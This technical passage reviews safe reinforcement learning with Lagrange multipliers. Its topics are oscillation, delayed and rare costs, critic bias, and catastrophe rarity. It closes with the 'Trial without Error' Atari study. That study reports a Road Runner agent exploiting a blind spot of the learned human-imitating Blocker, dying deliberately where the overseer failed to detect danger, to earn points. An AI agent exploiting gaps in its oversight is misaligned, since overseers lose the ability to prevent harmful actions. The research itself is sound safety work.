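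As in the smallest case, a neural policy drifts towards one extreme over several updates, at a speed that depends on the error in the multiplier λ. The objective is flat at the correct multiplier, which causes both the oscillation and the indifference.

### How sensitive is training to λ?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this sensitivity on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Four were navigation tasks, and four rewarded robots for moving fast but limited their speed. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, ten times each. The best λ differed between tasks and between budgets for the same task, and results varied widely between runs with identical settings.

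They then compared the best fixed λ with two automatic rules, the usual gradient update and a PID update. The table gives the average cost on the speed tasks with a budget of 400, plus or minus the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Task | Best fixed λ | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 429 ± 199 | 358 ± 35 | 347 ± 45 |
| Walker2d | 410 ± 319 | 382 ± 59 | 418 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |
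| Ant | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |

Indifference near the right penalty would produce the wide spread in the fixed-λ column, with some runs ending far above the budget and others far below. Other training noise may also contribute. The automatic rules held the cost within a narrower range on every task, so a multiplier that keeps changing has an advantage over even a well-chosen constant.

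Neither automatic rule was best in all 16 combinations of task and budget. The gradient update kept the average cost within budget in 12 of them and the PID update in 9. On a navigation task with a budget of 10, the PID update earned more than three times the return of the gradient update, but its cost was 27. These results are weak evidence against PID control because Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration, with no derivative term and a proportional coefficient of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues had used coefficients of 0.25 and 1, which are at least 2,500 times as large.

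The value of λ also affects how fast the policy should learn. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with λ held at 1 and then at 5. With λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the cost above the budget. With λ = 5, the lower rate worked better. A larger λ makes the objective steeper, so the same learning rate is more likely to overshoot. When λ oscillates, a well-tuned learning rate can therefore become too high or too low. Chen and colleagues lower the policy's learning rate as λ grows, and found that this made training more stable than constant rates did. Stooke and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by dividing the policy's objective by 1 + λ.

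### Adding curvature near the budget

Several newer methods leave the multiplier's update rule largely alone and change the policy's objective. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, return to the quadratic penalty. In the smallest case, adding −(σ/2)(x − d)² to the objective gives a single best value of x:

x = d + (1 − λ)/σ

If λ is 0.9 and σ is 2, the cost settles 0.05 above the budget. Without the quadratic term, the cost would rise without limit while λ stayed at 0.9. The quadratic penalty therefore damps the oscillation and removes the indifference. Dai and colleagues similarly prove that, in the general problem, the violation near the optimum is roughly the error in λ divided by σ. Their penalty takes effect slightly before the cost reaches the budget, and σ grows if violations persist.

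Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, argue that the same excess can call for different corrections. Where a small change in the policy's weights has a large effect on the cost, a strong correction overshoots. Where the cost hardly responds, a weak correction takes too long. Their method replaces λ in the policy update with:

λ + a × max(0, J_C − d)/‖∇J_C‖²

The gradient ∇J_C measures how steeply the expected cost changes with the weights, and the coefficient a, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The second term is zero when the cost is within budget, so the constrained problem keeps its original solutions.

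On all nine Safety Gymnasium tasks tested with a budget of 25, CSPO returned to the budget faster on average than both the ordinary multiplier and PID control. On one navigation task it took 3.1 epochs of 20,000 steps, compared with 7.1 for the ordinary multiplier and 6.5 for PID. The quadratic penalty of Dai and colleagues was faster than CSPO on three of the five speed tasks. Quicker recovery didn't always mean fewer violations or more reward. The ordinary multiplier violated the budget less often than CSPO on one navigation task, and PID control earned about 40% more reward than CSPO with the HalfCheetah robot while staying within budget.

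CSPO was also less sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate and starting value, although the agent stayed overcautious when λ started at 0.1 instead of 0.05 or less. The method needs an accurate estimate of the cost gradient. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may become noisy when costs are sparse, and they leave delayed costs to future work.

PID control's results depend heavily on who set it up. On the point robot's goal task with a cost budget of 25, Dai and colleagues reported a reward of 11.3, Belouadah and colleagues 6.4, and Spoor and colleagues 24.7, though in that last case the cost exceeded the budget. Training lengths and other details also differed, but the range is consistent with Dai and colleagues' complaint that PID is sensitive to its three coefficients.

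### What the convergence proofs guarantee

The burner example shows how λ can converge while the policy does not. If we ignore discounting and assume that training fully optimises the robot's policy after each change in λ, the robot switches between always and never leaving the burner on as λ crosses 5. With a budget of 0.01, one careless batch of episodes raises λ by 99 times as much as a careful batch lowers it. So in one batch out of every 100, every episode ends in a fire, and the other 99 batches have no fires. The average cost is exactly 0.01 and λ stays within 0.05 of its ideal value, but training never produces a policy that leaves the burner on in 1% of episodes.

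Müller, Ramponi and colleagues call this cancellation of errors in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023). They study learning an unknown CMDP with fixed-length episodes, a setting where earlier guarantees for multiplier methods bounded the weak regret. For the constraint, weak regret is the sum of J_C − d over all training episodes, so a very safe episode offsets an unsafe one. Strong regret adds only the positive excesses. In the smallest case with α = 0.01, the signed sum never exceeds 200, but the positive excesses add up to about 3,200 over 1,000 updates and keep growing.

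The weak guarantee is easier to prove because of how the update rule works. Since λ adds up α times the excess and never falls below zero, the signed sum of the excesses can't exceed λ/α when λ starts at zero. Proving that λ stays bounded is therefore enough to show that the average violation shrinks towards zero. But this doesn't guarantee that the policy at any particular update, including the last, meets the budget. An operator could save all the training policies and pick one at random for each episode, which would meet the budget on average, but some of those policies would be unsafe.

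Many proofs also require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. Chen and colleagues prove an error bound for the best multiplier found during training. One part of the bound shrinks as updates accumulate, another reflects incomplete optimisation of the policy, and the rest is proportional to the multiplier's learning rate. For a single cost of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, this last part is at least 5,000 times the learning rate. A rate of 0.01 therefore allows an error of 50, when the largest possible discounted return from rewards of up to 1 is 100. The bound may be loose, but making it small requires a very low rate. But in the smallest case, where the policy moves only a little at each update, a lower rate makes the swings larger, and at α = 0.0001 the cost would overshoot by 100. Stooke and colleagues also observe that a slow multiplier may allow many unsafe policies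 before the penalty takes full effect.

The proof for CSPO applies to an idealised version of the algorithm. It guarantees that this version reaches a point where the objective is nearly flat and the violation is small, though that point may not be the best policy. The bound on the number of updates grows with the sixth power of the required accuracy, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy could take a million times as many updates.

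Müller and colleagues prove a bound on the strong regret, using a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Up to logarithmic factors, the total violation grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero even when safe episodes aren't allowed to offset unsafe ones. Their algorithm applies to problems small enough to list every state and action, and it needs a policy already known to be safe with some margin. The agent first runs that policy repeatedly to learn how the environment behaves. For a given margin, the number of preliminary episodes the proof requires can grow with the fourth power of the episode's length.

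## What do delayed and rare costs do to the multiplier?

The smallest case oscillates even though every update of λ uses the current policy's true cost. When harm comes late, the cost estimate may reflect an older policy or leave out the harm altogether, and the estimate is mostly noise when harm is rare.

### Delay within an episode and training lag

The delay H is measured in steps within an episode and is 300 for the burner. The training lag L is the number of training updates before a change in the policy affects the cost estimate. Suppose an algorithm runs 100 complete episodes with a fixed policy and adds up their undiscounted costs before updating the policy and λ. The total includes the full cost of the fire at step 340, so L is zero even though H is 300.

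This no longer works if the algorithm discounts costs to the start of the episode. With γ = 0.99, the fire counts as 0.033, so a budget of 0.01 allows a fire in 30% of episodes instead of 1%.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, cumulative constraints are expected to both account for late feedback and enforce long-term safety. Summing undiscounted costs over complete episodes accounts for late feedback, although the survey's own formula discounts costs. But including late harm in a constraint doesn't give an algorithm a way to learn to avoid it, and the survey lists stability guarantees and learning under large delays among the open problems.

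### How a long delay becomes a training lag

Many algorithms update the policy before the episode ends. If the burner robot's policy changes every 100 steps, the decision at step 40 falls in the first batch and the fire in the fourth, three updates later. In general, L is at least roughly H divided by the number of steps between updates.

The lag can be much longer in off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience of earlier policies and often update at every step. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) make 20 updates per step on most tasks, and each one changes both the policy and λ. At that rate, the burner robot would make 6,000 updates between leaving the burner on and the fire.

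Cutting episodes short can hide the harm completely. Suppose a simulator restarts every episode at step 200 to save time. The measured cost is then always zero, even in the version of the example where the fire is certain, so λ falls at every update. Once λ drops below 5, the shortcut's reward outweighs its penalty, and λ never rises again because no fire is recorded. If the cut-off is instead random, anywhere from step 1 to step 500, only 32% of runs reach step 340, so the constraint allows about three times as many fires as intended. An algorithm can estimate the missing cost by adding the cost critic's prediction at the cut-off, but a critic trained only on episodes cut at step 200 has no fires in its training data.

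Old data cause a lag too. Off-policy algorithms train on steps drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. A buffer of a million steps holds 2,000 burner episodes, so a randomly drawn step is on average 1,000 episodes old. Some algorithms update λ using the cost critic's average prediction over such steps. If the robot used to leave the burner on, the buffer contains many states in which a fire is already unavoidable, and an accurate critic predicts a fire in all of them. λ can therefore keep rising after the robot has learned to turn the burner off, until new episodes replace the old ones. For the same reason, λ responds late if the robot later starts leaving the burner on.

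*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that the critic's bias on replayed states prevented agents from learning safe policies, and that a standard remedy for biased critics didn't help. The method therefore updates the multiplier λ with the actual undiscounted cost of each training episode. This also makes sense for delayed harm, provided the episodes are complete.

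Smoothing also adds lag. The controller in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) adjusts λ using a moving average of cost estimates from small batches, and then smooths the error again. If each average kept 90% of its old value at every update, for example, one average would lag a steadily changing cost by nine updates, and two in a row would lag it by 18.

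### What lag does to the oscillation

Take the smallest case again, but let λ respond to the cost of L updates ago:

dx/dt = 1 − λ

dλ/dt = α(x(t − L) − d)

If L is short compared with the period of the swings, x(t − L) is close to x − L dx/dt. Differentiating the first equation and substituting gives:

d²x/dt² = αL dx/dt − α(x − d)

The lag adds a positive multiple of dx/dt, which pushes x further in the direction it is already moving. This is negative damping of size αL, the opposite of friction. With α = 0.01 and L = 5, each swing is more than four times as large as the last, until λ reaches its floor of zero.

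If diminishing returns in the reward provide friction a, the swings die out only if a is greater than αL. With a = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the lag must therefore be less than about five updates. Proportional control helps less than this rule suggests, because the excess cost it uses is also out of date. With β = 0.2, the rule gives a limit of 20 updates, but solving the equation without the short-lag approximation gives about 6.5.

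These figures illustrate the mechanism in a model with one number, and they don't predict how much lag a neural policy can tolerate. They suggest that a slower multiplier is safer when feedback is late, because the negative damping is proportional to α, although a slower multiplier also has the drawback of a larger overshoot. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), among other works, already requires a slow multiplier.

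Research on games has produced proofs of the same effect. The Lagrangian can be treated as a game in which one player chooses the policy to raise the expression and the other chooses λ to lower it. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, study Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player learns from past results and adds a prediction based on the latest one. In a version that doesn't confine the strategies to probabilities, the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks at an exponential rate that depends on:

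m − n + ½

Here m is the delay in rounds, n is the weight on the prediction, and the ½ comes from learning in discrete steps. With n = 1 and no delay, the result is −½ and the players spiral in towards the equilibrium. A delay of one round changes it to +½, and they spiral outwards. A larger n cancels the effect of the delay. In simulations with a delay of 10, weights of 11 or more kept the players' losses from bad choices small, while weights from 1 to 9 produced large, oscillating losses.

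*Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) proves how fast such a method converges in a class of games that includes the smallest case if λ is allowed to be negative. If the players correct for the delay and predict one step ahead, the number of updates guaranteed to be enough grows with the fifth power of the delay, so a delay ten times as long can mean 100,000 times as many updates. Predicting further ahead, by about half the delay, reduces this to somewhat more than 100 times as many.

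In these papers, both players receive late but exact feedback. But a multiplier trained on rare harms gets only noisy samples, and this remedy amplifies the noise because it counts the latest sample more than m times.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty triggered by violations can come too late when cost estimates are delayed. Their method can raise λ before the average cost reaches the budget, because it adds a second average cost, weighted toward high-scoring episodes, and compares the sum with the budget. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost reaches half the budget.

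They prove convergence when λ responds to the previous policy, provided that the sensitivity of the best policy to λ, multiplied by the sensitivity of λ to the policy, is below 1. A disturbance then shrinks each time it passes around the loop between λ and the policy. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state and action.

In their tests with speed-limited robots, an ordinary multiplier left the cost over budget in 38.7% of logged updates for Ant and 41.7% for Walker2d. Their method reduced these figures to 6.7% and 13.0%. Starting early accounts for only part of the gain, because a variant with a fixed threshold at half the budget was still over budget in 24.8% of updates for Ant. Speeding costs are immediate, so these tests don't show how well the method handles long delays.

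### When the cost critic is wrong

When a critic estimates the cost, λ can move the wrong way even without any lag. Wu and colleagues point out that errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. A reward critic is still useful if all its predictions are far too high, as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but the multiplier update compares the estimated cost with a fixed budget. If the budget is 25, the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, λ falls when it should rise.

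These errors also tend to make costs look too low, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's prediction for each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. If the policy picks the action with the lower prediction, the predicted cost is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9, which is 1 below the true cost. The critic then trains its predictions for earlier steps on this low value, so the bias can build up along the chain.

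Wu and colleagues tested this with SAC-Lag, which adds a learned multiplier to the off-policy algorithm SAC. During training, they compared the critic's cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes under the current policy. On both example tasks, a Safety Gym button task and a speed-limited robot, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy kept to the budget poorly.

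Their remedy, CAL, trains four to six cost critics and estimates cost as their average prediction plus k times their standard deviation, usually with k = 0.5, so the estimate rises when the critics disagree. CAL also adds a quadratic penalty near the budget to damp oscillations. With k = 0, violations increased markedly, and the policy never settled within the budget on two of the three tasks in that comparison. A large k reduced reward. Without the quadratic penalty, performance oscillated severely.

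CAL reached about the same reward as the best on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data, but used at most 500,000 steps instead of 5 million. It also made more updates per step than the other off-policy methods tested. When Wu and colleagues gave those methods more updates on two tasks, their rewards improved but their constraint satisfaction did not.

Wu and colleagues report in a footnote that the supposedly cautious estimate was not above the true cost early in training on the button task, which they attribute to the sparsity of the cost. This matters more for rare harm, because six critics trained only on zeros may all predict zero for the burner, leaving no disagreement to serve as a warning.

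They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a bidding policy had to maximise what advertisers paid while meeting each advertiser's target return. The policy changed only once a week, over four weeks and 204.8 million bidding records. In the last week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the best competing method, and it missed the target return in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% for that method. Weekly updates limit how often the policy can respond to violations, but a week's data contain plenty of them, unlike data on rare catastrophes.

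The bias also occurs without replayed data. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared cost critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes for two on-policy methods, one of them PID control. The critics consistently underestimated the cost for both methods. Their remedy, MICE, stores recent states in which a cost occurred and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It brought the estimates close to the true values and reduced violations. Adding a constant instead worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

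In the burner example, MICE would store the fire at step 340 but not the decision at step 40. Its memory holds only unsafe states from the previous round of training, so it would usually be empty if fires are rare. Gao and colleagues suggest storing states with a high expected future cost instead. These could include step 41, but only if the critic already predicts the fire. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) suggests that off-policy methods could also use such a memory, and says that off-policy safe learning has been studied less.

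Other recent work corrects the critic more directly. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which learns from a fixed dataset, pushes predicted costs above a set level for unsafe actions and for actions missing from the data. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a cost critic with no lower limit fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the agent's return collapsed. This happened even though the multiplier used the actual cost of each episode, so a correct cost total doesn't protect the policy from a bad critic. Preventing the critic from predicting costs below zero avoided the failure.

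In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) estimate the critic's overall error as its average prediction over replayed states minus the measured average cost of recent episodes. They correct for this error when training the policy, but acknowledge that the correction is a heuristic because the two averages involve different states and different amounts of remaining time.

With delayed harm, that difference can be large. Suppose the burner robot always leaves the burner on and the critic is perfect. The critic's prediction averages 0.19 over all 500 steps because many states are close to the fire, while the measured cost, discounted to the start, is 0.03. The correction treats the difference of 0.16 as an error and subtracts it from every prediction. At step 40, this turns a correct prediction of 0.05 into −0.11, so leaving the burner on appears well within a budget of 0.01.

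### One fire in a thousand episodes

Using complete episodes and undiscounted costs in the multiplier update removes the lag and the critic's bias, but not the sampling noise. In the rare version of the burner example, a robot that always leaves the burner on has a fire in 1 of 1,000 episodes. Suppose the budget is 1 fire in 2,000 episodes (d = 0.0005), so the robot causes twice as many fires as allowed, and λ changes after every batch of 100 episodes.

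| Fires in the batch | Probability | Change in λ, divided by η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | −0.0005 |
| 1 | 9.1% | +0.0095 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | +0.0195 or more |

In nine batches out of ten, λ falls even though the robot is over budget. A batch with one fire raises λ by 19 times as much as one of those batches lowers it. On average, λ rises by 0.0005η per update, but the standard deviation of a single update is 0.0032η, about six times as large.

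The average drift grows in proportion to the number of updates and the noise grows with the square root of that number, so they are equal after 40 updates, or 4,000 episodes. In that time the budget allows two fires, and the careless robot causes four on average, with a standard deviation of two. About a quarter of the time it causes two or fewer and appears to be within budget. In the version with certain costs, a robot that leaves the burner on in half its episodes exceeds a budget of 0.01 by ten times the noise in a single batch.

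Changing the batch size doesn't reduce the 4,000 episodes the comparison takes. Assigning a larger cost to a fire doesn't help either, because the noise and the drift grow together. If the true rate p is twice the budget, the comparison takes about 4/p episodes, so a harm that occurs once in a million episodes would require about 4 million.

The size of each update to λ matters as well as its direction. The shortcut is worth 5 units and causes a fire with probability 0.001, so λ must reach 5,000 to deter the robot. With η = 0.05, this would take an average of 200 million updates and 20 million fires. With η = 100,000, it would take about 100 updates and ten fires, but a batch with one fire would raise λ by 950 and a batch with none would lower it by 50. If a fire raised λ from 4,900 to 5,850, the robot would avoid the shortcut for only about 17 updates before λ fell back to 5,000 and the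 shortcut became worth taking again.

Averaging over more batches reduces the noise but brings back the lag. A moving average of 40 batches runs about 20 updates behind. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms of their controller because their cost estimates were noisy. However, robots in Safety Gym touch hazards often enough for moderate smoothing to work.

A multiplier with no memory of earlier batches has the opposite drawback. When combined with PPO, Yu and colleagues' method recalculates λ from each batch alone. In the rare burner task, it would set λ to zero after every batch without a fire, and with their default settings, a batch with one fire would raise it to about 0.1 at most.

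Even a multiplier of exactly the right size can't make the robot safer using only the costs from a batch without a fire. λ scales the cost gradient, the part of the policy update that reduces harm. The recorded costs in such a batch are all zero, so the gradient computed from them is also zero, and multiplying it by 5,000 changes nothing. The reward gradient still favours the shortcut. In the nine updates out of ten that have no fire, any pressure to turn off the burner therefore has to come from a cost critic that has already learned from earlier fires.

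## Why is it harder to learn the cause of a rare catastrophe than the cause of a reward?

The cost critic can learn that the burner is dangerous only by connecting the fire at step 340 to the decision at step 40. A reward with the same delay and frequency would be just as hard to connect to its cause. But as the agent improves, its training data includes more rewards and fewer catastrophes, so the causes of rewards become easier to learn and the causes of catastrophes become harder.

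### What late rewards and late costs share

The critic usually corrects its predictions step by step, which is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. TD predictions are biased until information about a late event has travelled back through every step in between. Monte Carlo learning instead updates each prediction after the episode ends, moving it towards the total that followed. Its predictions are right on average but noisy, because the total includes everything else that happened after the action.

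Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, analyse both problems before proposing a way to spread late rewards over earlier steps. For TD learning, they consider a table of values that all start at zero and a reward that arrives only at the end of the episode. The value of an action taken i steps before the end can't change until about the i-th episode, and its first change is α^(i+1) times the reward, where α here is the critic's learning rate. In the certain version of the burner example with α = 0.1, the value of leaving the burner on at step 40 first changes in the 301st episode with a fire, by 10^−301.

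Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. Their theorem doesn't establish this by itself, because it gives only the size of the first change, and later changes are far larger. If the robot passes through the same states in every episode, the value at step 40 reaches half its final size after about 301/0.1, or roughly 3,000, fires, and that number grows in proportion to the delay. Their conclusion is about agents that wander through random sequences of states, which slows learning, but the learning times they measured also grew more slowly than an exponential. In one test, only the first action affected the expected reward, which came at the end. A TD method needed about 66,000 episodes to solve the task with a delay of 10 steps and 467,000 with a delay of 40, or seven times as many episodes for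 four times the delay. Monte Carlo learning went from 11,000 to 57,000.

The noise in Monte Carlo learning builds up differently. If V(s, a) is the variance of the return after action a in state s, and q is the expected return, then:

V(s, a) = Var[r] + γ²(E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[q(s′, a′)])

The first term is the randomness of the immediate reward, and the last is the randomness of which state and action come next. The middle term carries back all the variance from later steps. TD learning avoids this middle term by replacing the rest of the episode with a fixed prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that one source of randomness late in an episode can affect the estimates for a very large number of earlier state-action pairs. For short delays, this number grows exponentially with the delay, multiplying at each step by the average number of states that lead directly to a given state.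 Once the noise has reached nearly every state, the growth becomes linear.

In the burner example, suppose the robot also has a 1% chance of bumping into furniture on each of the 460 steps after step 40, and each bump has the same cost as a fire. The bumps alone give the total cost a standard deviation of about 2.1. When the fire is certain, about 36 episodes with each choice are enough for its extra cost to reach twice its standard error. When the fire is rare, the expected difference is only 0.001, and the same comparison takes about 36 million episodes with each choice. If the environment records fires separately from bumps, about 4,000 episodes with the burner on are enough. Mixing a rare catastrophe with common minor harms in one cost signal can therefore multiply the number of episodes needed to find its cause by thousands.

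### How much weight a late error gets

PPO and similar algorithms usually combine TD and Monte Carlo learning. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyse the standard combination. Applied to costs, it starts from the critic's error at each step:

δ_t = c_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V here is the critic's prediction for a state. The estimated advantage of the action at step t adds up this error and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

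A_t = δ_t + γκ δ_{t+1} + (γκ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The trace parameter κ lies between 0 and 1. (Most papers write it as λ, but it is unrelated to the multiplier.) With κ = 0, the estimate uses only the next prediction, as in TD learning. With κ = 1, the predictions in between cancel, leaving the discounted Monte Carlo total minus the critic's prediction. The table shows the weight of an error by how many steps after the action it occurs.

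| γ | κ | 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 300 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.002 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0.00000015 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.049 |

An untrained critic doesn't predict the fire, so its error appears at step 340. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, this error has a weight of about one in a hundred million at step 40. At step 330 its weight is 0.54, so the update discourages whatever housework the robot was doing ten steps before the fire. Raising γ alone barely helps, because κ still shrinks the weight by 5% per step.

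The decay does little harm once the critic is accurate. If the critic already predicts a fire from an unattended burner, its prediction jumps as soon as the robot walks away, and the prediction error appears at step 40 with full weight. Schulman and colleagues note that a κ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, while a γ below 1 always does. Because fires are rare, the critic stays inaccurate for a long time, and until it improves, the fires that do occur have almost no influence on the decision at step 40.

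Their advice on κ also comes from tasks unlike the burner. In experiments with a balancing pole and simulated robots that walked or stood up, they found that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. The walking robots earned reward for forward speed on every step, so feedback didn't take hundreds of steps to arrive.

Cutting experience into segments further limits how far back a later event can directly affect the advantage estimates. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same estimator with a sum that stops at the end of each segment. With segments of 100 steps, the fire falls in the fourth segment, so it can affect the advantage at step 40 only through the critic, whatever the value of κ.

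### Improvement makes catastrophes scarce

Suppose one choice at step 40 always leads to a prize and another always leads to a fire, and an untrained robot makes each choice in half of its episodes. A batch of 100 episodes then contains about 50 prizes and 50 fires. If training goes well, a later batch might contain 99 prizes and one fire.

In a case this simple, the robot could in principle learn as much from one missed prize as from one fire, but it may have to reduce fires much further than missed prizes. Once it collects 99% of the prizes, it is close to the maximum, and its designer could stop training. If it causes a fire in 1% of episodes, however, it may still be far above the allowed rate and have to keep improving, even though only one episode in 100 contains a fire. Each time it cuts the fire rate tenfold, it needs ten times as many episodes, on average, to encounter another fire.

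Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider driving data in which only a small share ρ is safety-critical, meaning that it contributes to the average gradient that makes driving safer. The remaining data add noise but contribute nothing on average. The ordinary gradient estimate then has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that sets the noncritical contributions to zero, or at least a million times when ρ = 10⁻⁶. This result assumes that the size of a sample's gradient doesn't depend on whether the sample is safety-critical, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible at the start of training. Setting the noncritical contributions to zero also requires a way to identify the critical data, and it doesn't produce any more of them.

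The critic's training data also become one-sided. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling a bag. If the data come from a safety policy that may never grasp the bag, the critic rarely learns what happens when the robot drags it along the table. A safety filter built on that critic must later evaluate such actions. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, describe a similar problem for walking robots. As falls become rare, the safety critic trains mostly on safe samples and may lose the ability to detect kinds of failure it previously recognised. They therefore store unsafe samples separately and include a fixed share of them in every batch.

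### What an accident-free record shows

Rarity also makes it hard to measure whether training has worked. If each episode has a probability p of a fire, the probability of no fires in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n episodes without a fire, an operator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the fire rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the robot meets a limit of 1 fire in 2,000 episodes requires about 6,000 episodes without a fire, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

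Measuring average reward takes far fewer episodes than measuring the rate of a rare catastrophe. If the return averages 250 with a standard deviation of 50, 100 episodes are enough to estimate the average to within about 10 units. Estimating a fire rate of 0.001 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 fires, or about 100,000 episodes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) also notes that plain random sampling is typically inefficient for well-designed systems because they rarely fail.

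The 3/n rule also assumes that the policy stays fixed. A robot that updates its policy every 100 episodes would change it 60 times in 6,000 episodes, and a clean record for the old versions doesn't guarantee that the newest one is safe. Liu and Feng estimate that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would average about 100 million miles per fatality. By the same rule, showing that one version of the software is at least that safe would take about 300 million miles without a fatality.

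### Exploration and near-misses

If a critic overestimates an action's reward, the agent tries the action, earns less than predicted, and the critic's estimate falls. An underestimated cost also encourages the agent to try the action, as Gao and colleagues point out, but the agent must experience a catastrophe to correct this error. In the rare version of the burner example, 999 out of 1,000 trials end without a fire and seem to confirm that the burner is harmless. An overestimated cost can also persist, because the agent stops trying the action and collects no evidence against the estimate.

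An agent can cause as many catastrophes as it needs to learn from in simulation, but not on a real machine. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) observes that earlier methods for learning to avoid danger have to sample dangerous states explicitly, which may damage the robot.

Designers also tend to give agents more help with rewards than with costs. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes how the navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium reward an agent for every movement towards a goal as well as for reaching it. The cost measures only violations, such as touching a hazard or leaving a safe region. A robot that passes a centimetre from a hazard therefore gets zero cost, the same as one that stays across the room.

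Liu and Feng argue that training on crash data alone is not enough, because the gradient also depends on near-misses in which the car avoided a crash. Crash recordings can also contain long uninformative stretches before anything dangerous happens. In the rare burner example, every episode with an unattended burner and no fire is a near-miss. Recording a small cost for each one would make the signal 1,000 times as frequent and remove the delay, but somebody would first have to know that unattended burners cause fires.

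### Human blocking in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent could learn three Atari games without a single catastrophe. The catastrophes they chose were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

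Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, which was harder, an early Blocker worked until the agent had played 16 million frames and learned to earn extra points by letting its pursuer, the Coyote, kill it in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. A new Blocker, trained after 20 minutes of correcting mistakes in the training labels, reduced deaths to 1 in 10,000 frames, compared with 1 in 200 without oversight.

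Another group of agents received a penalty for each catastrophe after the human phase, but nothing blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best return the agents achieved in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents still caused catastrophes at a low rate that showed no sign of falling to zero.

Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker protected it. The agent did so about once every 100,000 frames, or once every 100 episodes. The policy was random, so it might occasionally choose a bad action by chance, or continued training might have erased what the network had learned about the danger. The researchers tested both explanations by removing the randomness, stopping the training, or doing both.

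| Policy | Training | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Continues | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most likely action | Continues | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | Stopped | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most likely action | Stopped | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness made matters worse while training continued, but stopping the training reduced the attempts in both cases. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept swinging between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent had to attempt catastrophes periodically to relearn that they were bad, a case of what machine learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. ("Catastrophic" here refers to the severity of the memory loss, not to the harm.)

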